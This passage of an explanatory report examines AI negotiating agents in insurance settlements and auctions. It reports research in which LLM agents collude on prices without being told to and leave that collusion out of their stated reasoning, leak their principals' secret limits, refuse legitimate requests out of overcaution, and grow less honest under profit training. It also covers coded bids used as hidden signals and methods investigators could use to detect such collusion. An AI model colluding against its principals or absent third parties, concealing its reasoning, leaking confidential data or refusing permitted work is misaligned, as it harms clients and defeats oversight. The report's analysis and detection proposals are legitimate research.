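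Firms can't count on blaming the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Insurers have a defense that landlords lack, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate it. Claimants bringing a suit like the renters' would first have to argue that the exemption does not cover how insurers price claims.

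### Opposing agents that trade one case for another

The agents of an insurer and a large plaintiffs' firm might meet in hundreds of cases a year. In the game of chicken, where each could be hard or soft, a quarter of their cases went to trial and each side gained $15,000 on average. If they instead take turns yielding, the insurer's agent pays $110,000 in one case and the plaintiff's agent accepts $90,000 in the next. No case goes to trial, and each side gains $20,000 on average.

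Agents can keep taking turns without the threat of punishment that colluding sellers need to keep prices high. When it is the insurer's turn to hold firm, a plaintiff's agent that also holds firm ends up at trial, which is worth $10,000 less to its client than yielding. Each agent therefore does best by sticking to the pattern, however little weight it gives to future cases. The agents only need a way to know whose turn it is, and the order in which cases arrive would be enough.

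Plaintiffs as a group do better on average under this arrangement than they would under chicken, so it is hard to call it collusion against them. But a client loses if their case comes up when it is their agent's turn to yield. Two people with identical injuries would receive settlements $20,000 apart, and neither would know why. The trade becomes worse if the agents stop alternating and the firm's agent regularly gives up small cases to do well in the large ones that attract new clients.

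A firm's fees can also give it a reason to accept less from the insurer. Suppose the firm keeps a third of each settlement, and holding out for $100,000 instead of accepting $90,000 takes $5,000 of extra work. The firm earns $28,333 by holding out, after paying for that work, and $30,000 by settling quickly. The client gets $60,000 from the quick settlement instead of $66,667. Software could reduce this conflict. If it cut the extra work to $500, the firm would earn more by holding out. But the conflict could return if the firm judged its agent by the number of cases closed per day.

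Human lawyers have been accused of this kind of trade. In the 1990s a group of asbestos companies told lawyers with thousands of pending cases that they would resist settling those cases without some protection against future claims. The lawyers then negotiated terms for people who had not yet sued and were not their clients, and the companies agreed to settle the pending cases separately. The trial judge found no collusion. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected the class settlement for the future claimants without needing to find collusion, partly because people who were already ill and people who might fall ill later had conflicting interests.

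American professional rules generally require a lawyer who settles several clients' claims together to get each client's informed, written consent. Two programs that took turns conceding would probably escape notice under such a rule, because each case would settle separately and no document would link the settlements.

Nobody has yet tested whether opposing settlement agents would trade cases, yielding in one to win the next. The closest pricing study is *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which agents that sold several products divided up the market without being told to and without communicating directly. Those agents were rivals on the same side of the market, but leaving one product to a competitor in return for another is much like trading cases. In Anthropic's software experiment, agents with truly opposed orders did strike a deal at two principals' expense.

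### Deals at the expense of someone outside the talks

Both sides of a lawsuit can also gain by shifting a cost to a third party. Suppose a case would settle for $100,000, and the plaintiff's health insurer is entitled to whatever part of the settlement covers medical bills. If the agents label $60,000 as medical costs, the plaintiff keeps $40,000. If they instead settle for $90,000 and label only $40,000 as medical costs, the plaintiff keeps $50,000, the defendant's insurer saves $10,000, and the health insurer loses $20,000.

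This kind of collusion requires only that the party who pays is absent and can't easily check the terms. Both principals gain from the single deal, so neither has a reason to break or report it, and it needs no patience, repeated meetings or threats. An agent might find such a deal without intending to cheat, simply because its instructions were to maximize what the client keeps and did not mention the health insurer.

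Class actions show how this can happen with people. A lawyer negotiates for thousands of class members, most of whom never read the terms. Suppose a company is ready to pay $8 million to the class and $2 million in legal fees. If it instead offered $5 million to the class and $3 million in fees, the company would save $2 million, the lawyers would gain $1 million, and the class would lose $3 million. American judges must therefore approve class settlements before they take effect. In the RealPage case, as Strupp reports, the court had to find the deal fair and adequate for the renters it would bind. Most two-party injury settlements get no such review.

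The pricing experiments are fairly good evidence for this risk, since the customers there were also outsiders who paid for an arrangement between agents. However, members of a price cartel are tempted to undercut one another, and undercutting broke up the deal on bottled water within a day. The parties to a settlement that shifts costs onto an outsider have no comparable incentive to break it. No published experiment has yet tested whether two negotiating agents give less attention to the share of a lienholder, or anyone else with a stake in the money, who is outside the negotiation.

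### Telling collusion from agreement

A message in which sellers agree on a price is evidence of collusion, because sellers are supposed to compete. But opposing parties in a lawsuit are supposed to talk and reach agreement. Good negotiation between them should produce a high settlement rate, friendly messages and prices near the middle of the bargaining range, so these signs don't by themselves show collusion.

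Reading the agents' reasoning will catch only some collusion. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, though the agents kept prices high partly to avoid one. Bichler and colleagues warn that a model's explanations can be incomplete or untrue. Asking a model beforehand whether it would help a user collude is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, its answer was that it would not, even though agents built on GPT-4 were charging collusive prices at the time.

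Investigators can test a software agent in a way they can't test a person, by rerunning it from the same starting point with one thing changed, as Fish and colleagues did with their agents' notes. To look for traded cases, an investigator could give the firm's agent one client's file by itself, many times over, and then repeat the runs with a second client's case against the same insurer added. If the first client's average settlement fell from $100,000 to $90,000 with no change to that client's file, the agent may have accepted less in that case to get more in the other. There could also be an innocent reason, such as the firm being able to afford only one trial that month, so the firm should have a chance to explain.

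The same method works for shared valuation software. An investigator could remove the other insurers' data, refit the program and see whether its figures rise. Some change is normal because a program with less data makes more errors, but those errors should fall both above and below what courts award. If the pooled version values nearly every kind of injury below the awards and the separate versions do not, greater accuracy can't explain the difference. For deals that shift costs, the investigator could tell both agents that the health insurer will see the terms, then check whether they choose different labels.

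All of these tests require access to the programs, which a claimant with one settlement will not have. A regulator could demand access from an insurer, as the states did with Allstate. Without the programs, the next best evidence is a large set of settlements that shows whether clients fare worse when the same two agents often negotiate with each other. Confidentiality clauses keep most settlement figures private, and the organizations with enough of them to make the comparison are mainly the insurers and software vendors whose conduct is in question.

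## What does auction research show about machines bidding against machines?

Most settlement figures are secret, so much of the best evidence on automated bidding comes from auctions. Auctions have exact rules, so economists can calculate what each bidder should do and compare that with what a program does. Automated bidding is also routine in auctions. For example, websites auction advertising space in a fraction of a second, and many advertisers leave the bidding to software.

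Blind bidding, the procedure Cybersettle used, is what economists call a sealed-bid double auction, because a buyer and a seller both submit secret bids. In a settlement, the insurer is the buyer, since it pays the plaintiff to give up the claim.

### Why both sides shade their figures

The standard model comes from Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A buyer values an item at *v* and a seller values it at *c*. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

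If both submitted their true values, every worthwhile trade would happen. But a buyer who raises a bid by a cent wins only a few extra trades and pays half a cent more in every trade that would have happened anyway. So the buyer bids less than *v*, and the seller asks for more than *c* for the same reason. In the equilibrium economists usually study, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

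To check the buyer's formula, suppose the seller follows the other one. The seller's asks then range evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A buyer who raises a bid of *b* slightly gains *v* − *b* on each extra trade, but pays half the increase on every trade with an ask between 1/4 and *b*. The gain and the cost balance when

*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, puts the average gain at 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade went through. The traders therefore capture 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gain. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

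For a settlement, suppose the plaintiff's and the insurer's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from $60,000 to $140,000. The plaintiff demands $40,000 plus two-thirds of their limit, and the insurer offers $26,667 plus two-thirds of its own. With the limits from the running example, $80,000 and $120,000, the demand is $93,333 and the offer is $106,667, so the case settles at $100,000. If the limits are $95,000 and $110,000, the demand is $103,333 and the offer is $100,000, so the case goes to trial, even though any price between $95,000 and $110,000 would have suited both sides. This happens whenever the limits overlap by less than $20,000.

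Even this result requires each side to predict correctly how much the other will shade. Crawford also considers naive bidders, who assume that the other side's figure could be anything from 0 to 1. They shade more, and trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. A simpler procedure avoids this guesswork. Software proposes one price, and each side secretly accepts or refuses it. Neither side can gain by lying, because its answer doesn't change the price.

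| Procedure | When the case settles | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Blind bidding in equilibrium | The limits overlap by at least $20,000 | 84% |
| Software proposes $100,000 | The plaintiff would take $100,000 and the insurer would pay it | 75% |
| Blind bidding by naive bidders | The limits overlap by at least $40,000 | 25% |

People usually do much better than the naive bidders. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, they captured a large part of the possible gains and bid roughly as the equilibrium predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also found that bids agreed well with the equilibrium when people bargained for 50 rounds, though someone with a single injury claim doesn't get that practice.

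Blind bidding produces fewer deals than honest bidding would, but it may still save some that ordinary haggling would lose. Gertner and Miller (1995), in *Settlement Escrows*, proposed adding a similar procedure to pretrial talks. They argued that a party could make a reasonable offer without looking weak, because the offer stays secret unless it leads to a settlement. In a later experiment, *Settlement escrows* (2004), this option significantly raised settlement rates when the two sides had different information. A registered trial, *Online Dispute Resolution*, will compare direct bargaining with versions of blind bidding, including one that lets people revise their bids after a failed round and one in which software sometimes suggests a compromise.

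### What no software mediator can do

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even a cleverer mediator couldn't recover the missing 16%. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value, with the two values drawn independently from overlapping ranges. Under these conditions, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade while keeping both parties willing to take part and using no outside money.

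The theorem covers every possible set of rules. Suppose a mediator asks for both true limits and promises to shade each one as its owner would have. The parties then have no reason to lie, but the mediator reaches the same deals as blind bidding and misses the same ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this idea, called the revelation principle, to replace any procedure with an equivalent one in which honesty is an equilibrium. They then showed that no honest procedure can achieve every mutually beneficial deal without an outside subsidy.

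An outside subsidy can solve the problem if the insurer pays the figure that the plaintiff submits and the plaintiff receives the figure that the insurer submits. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, so both submit their true limits and every worthwhile case settles. With limits of $80,000 and $120,000, the insurer pays $80,000, the plaintiff receives $120,000, and the outsider supplies the other $40,000, which is the whole surplus from settling. The outsider always pays the whole surplus. In the settlement version of the model, this averages about $13,300 per pair of parties, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

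The parties could also collude to cheat the outsider. If the plaintiff submitted zero and the insurer submitted $1 million, they could share $1 million of the outsider's money. Brams and Mitts, who apply auction theory to legal bargaining, discuss both honesty and collusion in procedures that pay the parties a bonus.

Without a subsidy, the most any procedure can achieve in the Chatterjee–Samuelson example is 27/32 of the possible gains. Crawford notes that blind bidding usually falls short of the best possible procedure when values are distributed differently. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

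The theorem doesn't apply to some disputes. If plaintiffs never need more than $90,000 to settle and insurers will always pay at least $110,000, a fixed price of $100,000 settles every case. The theorem also wouldn't apply if software could verify both limits instead of asking the parties for them. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich or poor it is. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops this assumption and constructs an efficient procedure, but the procedure needs a lottery to decide who gets the item when the two values are nearly equal.

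The assumption that the two limits are independent often fails in lawsuits. A plaintiff who knows that an injury is severe also knows that a trial would cost the insurer more. Even then, a mediator can't always settle every case. For example, weaker plaintiffs might accept $40,000 while stronger ones need $120,000. A procedure that settles every case has to pay both groups the same amount on average, or plaintiffs would claim to belong to the better-paid group. That amount must be at least $120,000. If only 40% of plaintiffs have strong cases, going to trial costs the insurer less than that on average, so it would refuse.

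### How the rules change what programs learn

Both models assume that bidders already know how to bid. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied programs that have to learn. Two Q-learning programs bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each program kept a running estimate of the value of each bid but no record of its rival's past bids. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each for every set of auction rules.

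In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the losing bid. The programs learned to bid 0.95, so the seller received 0.95. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller received only 0.24 on average. However, theory predicts nearly the same revenue under both rules if the bidders play each auction separately.

The difference arises when the programs experiment. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The loser searches for a better bid, and eventually both bid 0.35 and earn an average of 0.325 each. Each program's estimate of what a 0.30 bid earns still reflects the earlier, better results, so both drift back down. In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival at 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It has no reason to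 keep its bid just above the rival's, so the bids climb and stay high.

Banchio and Skrzypacz then changed the first-price auction by telling the programs, after each round, the lowest bid that would have won. A program could now calculate that 0.30 would have lost to a rival bidding 0.35, so its estimate for 0.30 fell too, and the programs stopped returning to low bids. Bids rose close to the competitive level. Google had started giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved a large part of its advertising business to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with longer memories might instead use the extra information to collude.

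Later work makes the gap between the two kinds of auction look less general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depended on how the researchers had set up the Q-learning programs. Banchio and Skrzypacz had started all the programs' estimates unrealistically high to make them try every bid. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the type of auction hardly affected revenue when Q-learning programs bid, and the number of bidders mattered most. Second-price auctions earned more with two other learning methods, while first-price auctions earned more with programs that pace their spending. Designers of bidding procedures would therefore have to test them with the programs that people use.

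Second-price auctions have their own weakness if the bidding programs can pay each other. Suppose the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. If both bid what the item is worth to them, the winner pays 0.5. If the winner instead paid the rival 0.1 to bid zero, the winner would be 0.4 better off and the rival 0.1 better off, at the seller's expense. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proved that second-price auctions are unstable for a broad class of learning programs when such payments are possible.

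### Lying to your own agent

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that a principal can do better by lying to its own bidding agent about what the item is worth, even though the agent is trying to get the best result for the principal. The paper studies programs that learn to do about as well, over many auctions, as the best single bid would have done.

In one second-price example, the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. The low bidder's agent loses no matter what it bids, so it never learns to prefer 0.5 to a lower bid. Its bids spread out between 0 and 0.5, and the winner pays only about 0.27 on average. If the item is instead worth 0.4 to you and 0.5 to your rival, you always lose when you tell your agent the truth, but when you claim the item is worth 1, your agent nearly always wins, pays about 0.27 and earns you about 0.13 each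 time.

When agents bid in first-price auctions, the winner's average price approaches the rival's value, and nobody gains in the long run by lying to their own agent. This reverses the usual advice for people bidding for themselves, which is to bid honestly in a second-price auction and below their value in a first-price one. Kolumbus and Nisan's proof for first-price auctions requires the pattern of bids to settle down, which it did in their simulations.

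Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, extend the idea beyond auctions. In one example, two competing firms use agents to decide how much to produce. If one firm understates its costs to its own agent, that agent produces more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The firm's profit rises by 12.5%. But the rival has the same incentive, and when each firm gives its best reply to the other's lie, each earns 28% less than if both had been honest. In other games, the lies cancel out and both players get the same result as if they had been honest.

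The trick works because the other side's agent adapts. An insurer might tell its agent that a trial would cost $100,000 instead of the true $120,000, so the agent would refuse to pay more than $100,000. Over hundreds of cases, a learning agent at a large plaintiffs' firm would find that higher demands fail and start asking for less. But if the firm had told its own agent never to accept less than $105,000, there would be no amount both agents could accept.

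A person with one claim has much less to gain, because one case hardly changes what the insurer's agent has learned. Lying can also make an agent shade a figure that the client has already shaded. Suppose a plaintiff who knows about blind bidding has a real limit of $80,000 but tells the agent $93,333. The agent takes that as the true limit, shades it again and demands $102,222. If the insurer makes the same mistake, it reports its $120,000 limit as $106,667 and its agent offers $97,778. The demand is now higher than the offer, so the case goes to trial and the two sides lose the $40,000 they could have shared by settling. If only the plaintiff lied, this case would settle at a higher price, but on average the plaintiff would lose more from failed deals than they gained from higher prices. Vendors should therefore tell clients whether to enter their true limit or an opening demand.

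### Messages hidden in the bids

Bidders can also send messages through the amounts they bid. In 1996 and 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned hundreds of radio licenses at the same time, over many rounds, and published the bids after each one. The phone company US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for license number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licenses in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod could see from the last three digits that US West was retaliating for its bids on Rochester. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester, and then won back the Iowa licenses at higher prices.

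The commission later made bidders choose from a list of preset amounts, which prevented such codes. People had devised the coded bids, but a program could search thousands of figures for a pattern much faster than a person.

An insurer and a plaintiffs' firm with many open cases could use the same code. An offer of $95,412 in one case might mean that the firm should soften its demands in file 412. Software that rounds every figure to the nearest $1,000 would remove the code with little downside. Rounding would not stop an agent from retaliating in one case for a hard line in another, since a sudden low offer can send the message without a code. Blind bidding makes both coded offers and retaliation harder because it hides bids that don't lead to a settlement.

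### Language models as bidders

A language model can get an auction's rules from its prompt instead of learning them over a million auctions. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction with three agents that valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. In this type of auction, bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. In 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid 90 every time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid 90 only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

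With both models, the agent that valued the item most won every auction, so the errors were harmless. But if the closest rival had valued the item at 88, a bid of 75 would have lost. A company that checked only who won would miss this problem. Both models are small and long outdated, so the experiment is better evidence that models differ than of how well current agents bid.

The way an auction presents its rules can matter too. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compared sealed second-price auctions with rising-price auctions, in which each agent decides at every step whether to stay in. Both produce the same winner and price if everyone bids correctly, but the agent's decisions are easier in the second. According to the paper's full title, simple interfaces "steer LLM agents." *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) concludes that different types of auction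 rank in the same order whether the bidders are language models or people. Language models could therefore help a designer choose between two procedures, even if their individual bids are unlike people's.

Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide two goods that they valued differently. An even split of both goods would achieve 75% of the greatest joint gain. When the agents talked freely, the smaller model's deals achieved 75% and Scout's 76%. A fixed format for offers and replies raised Scout's result to 84% but left the smaller model's almost unchanged, so clear rules seem to help agents that are capable enough to use them.

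### From many bidders to two opponents

Shading does the most harm when there is only one buyer and one seller, as in a settlement. The usual remedy is competition. According to the survey *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), the gains lost in a double auction shrink with the square of the number of traders on each side, so going from two buyers and two sellers to ten of each would cut the loss to roughly a twenty-fifth. An insurer with 1,000 open claims doesn't get this benefit, because claimants cannot shop around and each claim still has one buyer and one seller.

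When Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs bid 0.24, the seller lost revenue, but the item still sold. In settlement bargaining, if an insurer offers far less than it would pay and a plaintiff demands far more than they would accept, they go to trial and lose what they would have saved by settling. Failed deals might teach agents to bid more reasonably, or one agent might learn to give way while the other learns to hold out, as in the game of chicken. The auction experiments can't show which would happen, because all their bidders were buyers.

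Learning from experience would also be slow. An insurer that settled 1,000 claims a day would need almost three years to match the million auctions in each of those simulations. It could train its agent on simulated plaintiffs instead, but the agent would then learn to exploit the simulation.

The point about who sets the price does apply to settlements. Whenever a party's own figure affects what it pays or receives, that party has a reason to shade it, and a second-price rule can't remove that reason between two opponents without outside money. Lying to one's own agent and coded offers are mainly risks between large firms that meet in many cases. For a person with one claim, the greater danger is an insurer that is much better at shading. A single proposed price removes that advantage, though in the Chatterjee–Samuelson example the parties get 75% of the possible surplus instead of 84%.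 The claimant may find that loss worth accepting, provided the insurer does not choose the price.

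## What do offers and settlement patterns give away?

Shading a figure protects a party only while the other side cannot work out the party's true limit. Every offer gives a clue to that limit, and a program that concedes by a fixed rule can reveal it exactly.

### Inferring a limit from concessions

Suppose a plaintiff's agent has a limit of $80,000 and always concedes 30% of the remaining distance to it, like the crude rule that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. Its first three demands are $120,000, $108,000 and $99,600. The first concession is $12,000 and the second is $8,400, or 70% as much. If each later concession is again 70% of the one before, they will add up to another $19,600, which brings the demand down to $80,000. The insurer can therefore calculate the limit after three demands, even if it did not know about the 30% beforehand. For any three successive offers *x*, *y*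 and *z* from such an agent,

limit = (*xz* − *y*²)/(*x* + *z* − 2*y*)

Most bargainers are less regular, so an opponent has to work with probabilities. Suppose the insurer thinks the plaintiff's limit is equally likely to be $80,000 or $95,000. It knows from past cases that plaintiffs with the lower limit concede at least $10,000 in a round 60% of the time, and those with the higher limit only 20% of the time. When the plaintiff makes a concession that large, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the lower limit:

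(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

A second large concession raises the probability to 90%, while a small one lowers it to 60%. These results are only as reliable as the input figures of 60% and 20%, and a plaintiff who knows how the insurer reasons has a reason to concede slowly.

Researchers built programs that make such inferences long before language models could bargain. Many of these programs took part in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between negotiating programs. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes two main ways to estimate an opponent's preferences. Frequency models count how often each term appears in the opponent's offers. If a plaintiff's agent keeps changing the amount but always asks for payment within 30 days, the model rates quick payment as important to the plaintiff. Bayesian models start with several possible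 sets of preferences and update the probability of each after every offer, as in the calculation above.

*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) describes other models that estimate what an opponent will accept, how it will bid next and when its deadline falls, which helps an agent judge whether stalling would work. The agent in *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025), which narrowly came second on individual results in the 2022 contest, classified opponents by the pattern of their bids and adjusted its own bidding accordingly.

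Encryption does not prevent any of this, because the opponent has to see the offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent bargaining over a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Applying the formula above to these offers gives an estimated limit of about $3,017.

Rani also trained three standard prediction programs on simulated negotiations in which the agent's limit lay between $2,000 and $8,000. The programs estimated the limit to within about $300 in 82 to 83% of cases, compared with 10% for always guessing the middle of the range. The simulated agent's limit was unusually easy to infer because its offers followed a fixed curve that ended exactly at that limit.

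When Rani added random noise to the offers, the programs succeeded only 33 to 40% of the time. But the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and talks took about 1.4 times as long. The agreed price also rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the agent's limit. Rani reports this as a slight improvement in value, but it is worse for a buyer, who pays more.

An agent's timing can also reveal its limit. Roy and Singh (2026) designed agents that keep their data on the user's own device. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, they acknowledge that opponents could still learn from how quickly an agent replies and how it concedes. Opponents could also exploit a predictable agent with strategic delays or extreme offers.

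### Agents that state their limits

If an agent states its limit, the opponent doesn't need statistics to infer it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models bargain for simulated consumers over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. Each agent's instructions included the worst deal its principal would accept. The models disclosed this limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

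Liu measured the damage from disclosing a limit using a rule-based agent that captured 70% of the gain it could have achieved. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit, its gain fell to zero. This is the worst case, because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly the disclosed limit and hold to it. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

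Pressure from the other side makes secrets harder to keep. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman selling a car who tells her agent not to reveal her $12,000 minimum or her eagerness to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent names $12,000. It then agrees to $11,500 and adds that she seems "pretty motivated."

Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks like this. Nine of them mostly resisted pressure while still following their principal's requests, but as a group they leaked in 12% of runs on one set of tasks and 18% on another. Three others leaked in only 1 to 3% of runs, but they failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% and 82%. Such a model might refuse to summarize the seller's own notes for her. (The remaining model fell in between.)

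Agents hint at private information more often than they disclose it outright. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 fully disclosed 11.0% of its private information in group negotiations and partly disclosed or hinted at another 48.8%. Explicit instructions to keep the information private reduced leakage by only about 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now old, but the results suggest that such instructions are weak protection.

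A safer design would keep the limit out of the agent's instructions and have a separate program approve or reject each deal. An agent that never sees the limit can't reveal it, but it also can't plan its concessions around it, so it might walk away from a deal its principal would have taken.

### Does knowing the limit help the other side?

A leaked limit does less harm if the other side's agent can't use it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model haggled with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice, in up to six rounds of simultaneous offers. Deals closed at the midpoint of the two offers, as in blind bidding.

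The agent that knew less got more of the surplus. The buyer got 58 to 70%, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both sides' limits, and the seller got 62 to 68% when only the buyer knew them.

In about two-thirds of these talks, the uninformed agent opened with a price the other side could never accept. It then made large concessions but still finished ahead. The informed agent opened more softly and gave up more than it did when both sides knew everything. For example, suppose an insurer's agent knows the plaintiff would take $80,000, but the plaintiff's agent doesn't know the insurer will pay at most $120,000. If the plaintiff's agent opens at $150,000, the insurer's agent might still raise its offers.

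Knowing the other side's priorities did not help much either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale. When the seller's agent received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's agent understood the list but tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for anything in return.

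Zhang and colleagues found something similar when agents had to estimate the simulator's hidden traits themselves. The estimates did not improve over ten rounds. Grok 4.20 estimated the traits most accurately but ranked ninth of 13 in the share of the bargaining range it captured. Some agents can still use a leaked limit well, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the same test.

The order of offers probably explains part of the difference. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had a buyer and a seller bargain over one item and gave only one of them the other's exact limit. When the seller made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, knowing the buyer's limit raised its gain with all ten models tested, compared with talks in which both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer instead, the informed seller did no better with nine of the ten. A plaintiff's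 limit is therefore most valuable to an insurer that can make the final offer before trial.

Training could also teach agents to exploit what they know. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximize its profit as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, the price moved in its favor by about 45% of the surplus. Its messages also became less honest. A plaintiff would be taking a risk by relying on insurers' agents to remain as soft as the untrained ones.

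### Finding a ceiling by asking

An opponent can learn more by using its offers as tests. Suppose an insurer's agent accepts any demand up to a secret ceiling of $107,300 and refuses anything higher. If there is no penalty for a refused demand, a plaintiff's agent can start at $120,000 and come down by $1,000 at a time. The insurer's agent accepts the fourteenth demand, $107,000. At one demand a second, the plaintiff's agent gets within $300 of the ceiling in less than 15 seconds.

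A law firm with several similar claims can find the ceiling in far fewer demands, provided the insurer applies the same rule to all of them. The firm knows only that the ceiling lies between $80,000 and $120,000, so it first demands the midpoint, $100,000. Each answer rules out half the remaining range:

| Demand | Answer | The ceiling must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Accepted | $100,000 and $120,000 |
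| $110,000 | Refused | $100,000 and $110,000 |
| $105,000 | Accepted | $105,000 and $110,000 |
| $107,500 | Refused | $105,000 and $107,500 |
| $106,250 | Accepted | $106,250 and $107,500 |
| $106,875 | Accepted | $106,875 and $107,500 |

Six demands always narrow a $40,000 range to $625, because each one halves it. The firm can now demand $106,875 in every similar case. Over the next 100 claims, that brings in $687,500 more than demanding $100,000 would.

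Each accepted demand settles a real claim, so this search uses up four claims. Those four clients together receive $11,075 less than the insurer's agent would have paid. The firm could spare them this loss if the insurer's agent answered hypothetical questions, such as whether $110,000 would settle the case, because the firm could then ask all six questions in one claim.

Real injuries differ, so a firm would need more than six demands to separate the insurer's rule from the differences between its own clients. But the demands look like ordinary bargaining, so the firm would not need to hide them.

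Blind bidding hides unsuccessful offers but can reveal successful ones. In the earlier Cybersettle example, the plaintiff demanded $95,000 in the third round and the case settled at the midpoint, $100,000. The plaintiff's lawyer can work out that the insurer offered $105,000 and use that figure in the next case.

### What the defenses cost

An insurer can make its ceiling harder to find by drawing a new one at random for each claim. Suppose a refusal is final, so the plaintiff then goes to trial and nets $80,000 on average, while the insurer pays $120,000 with costs. Once a firm has learned the range of possible ceilings, it can calculate the best demand:

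| Insurer's ceiling | Firm's best demand | Cases that go to trial | Insurer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $107,300 | $107,300 | 0% | $107,300 |
| Random, $95,000 to $105,000 | $95,000 | 0% | $95,000 |
| Random, $90,000 to $110,000 | $95,000 | 25% | $101,250 |

With the narrow range, the firm asks for $95,000 because the possible gain from a higher demand is too small to justify the risk of losing the deal. The insurer saves money without losing a deal, but it would save just as much with a fixed ceiling of $95,000. Randomizing the ceiling helps only while the firm is still learning the range. With the wide range, a quarter of cases go to trial, which wastes an average of $10,000 per claim.

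The agent also has to keep the same ceiling throughout a claim. If it drew a new one from the wide range for every demand, a plaintiff's agent could keep asking for $109,000. Each attempt would have a 5% chance of success, so at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Rani similarly warns that an opponent may be able to see through random noise in offers by comparing many negotiations with the same agent. However, Rani tested only observers who watch the talks and leaves opponents who probe with their own offers to future research.

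Limiting each claimant to a few demands stops the slow descent from $120,000. It does little against a firm with many claims, because the search above never needed more than two demands per claim. The limit can also end honest talks too soon. The plaintiff in the Cybersettle example settled only on the third demand, so a limit of two would have sent that case to trial.

An insurer could instead stop its agent from answering mechanically. The agent might ignore hypothetical questions, answer a demand with a counteroffer rather than a yes or no, or wait for a person to review the demand. But delay costs both sides money, and the other side can analyze the pattern of concessions in the counteroffers. An agent told to be suspicious may also refuse to engage with sincere offers, much as the three most secretive models in Li and Shi's test refused their own principals' requests.

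### What one settlement teaches the next claimant

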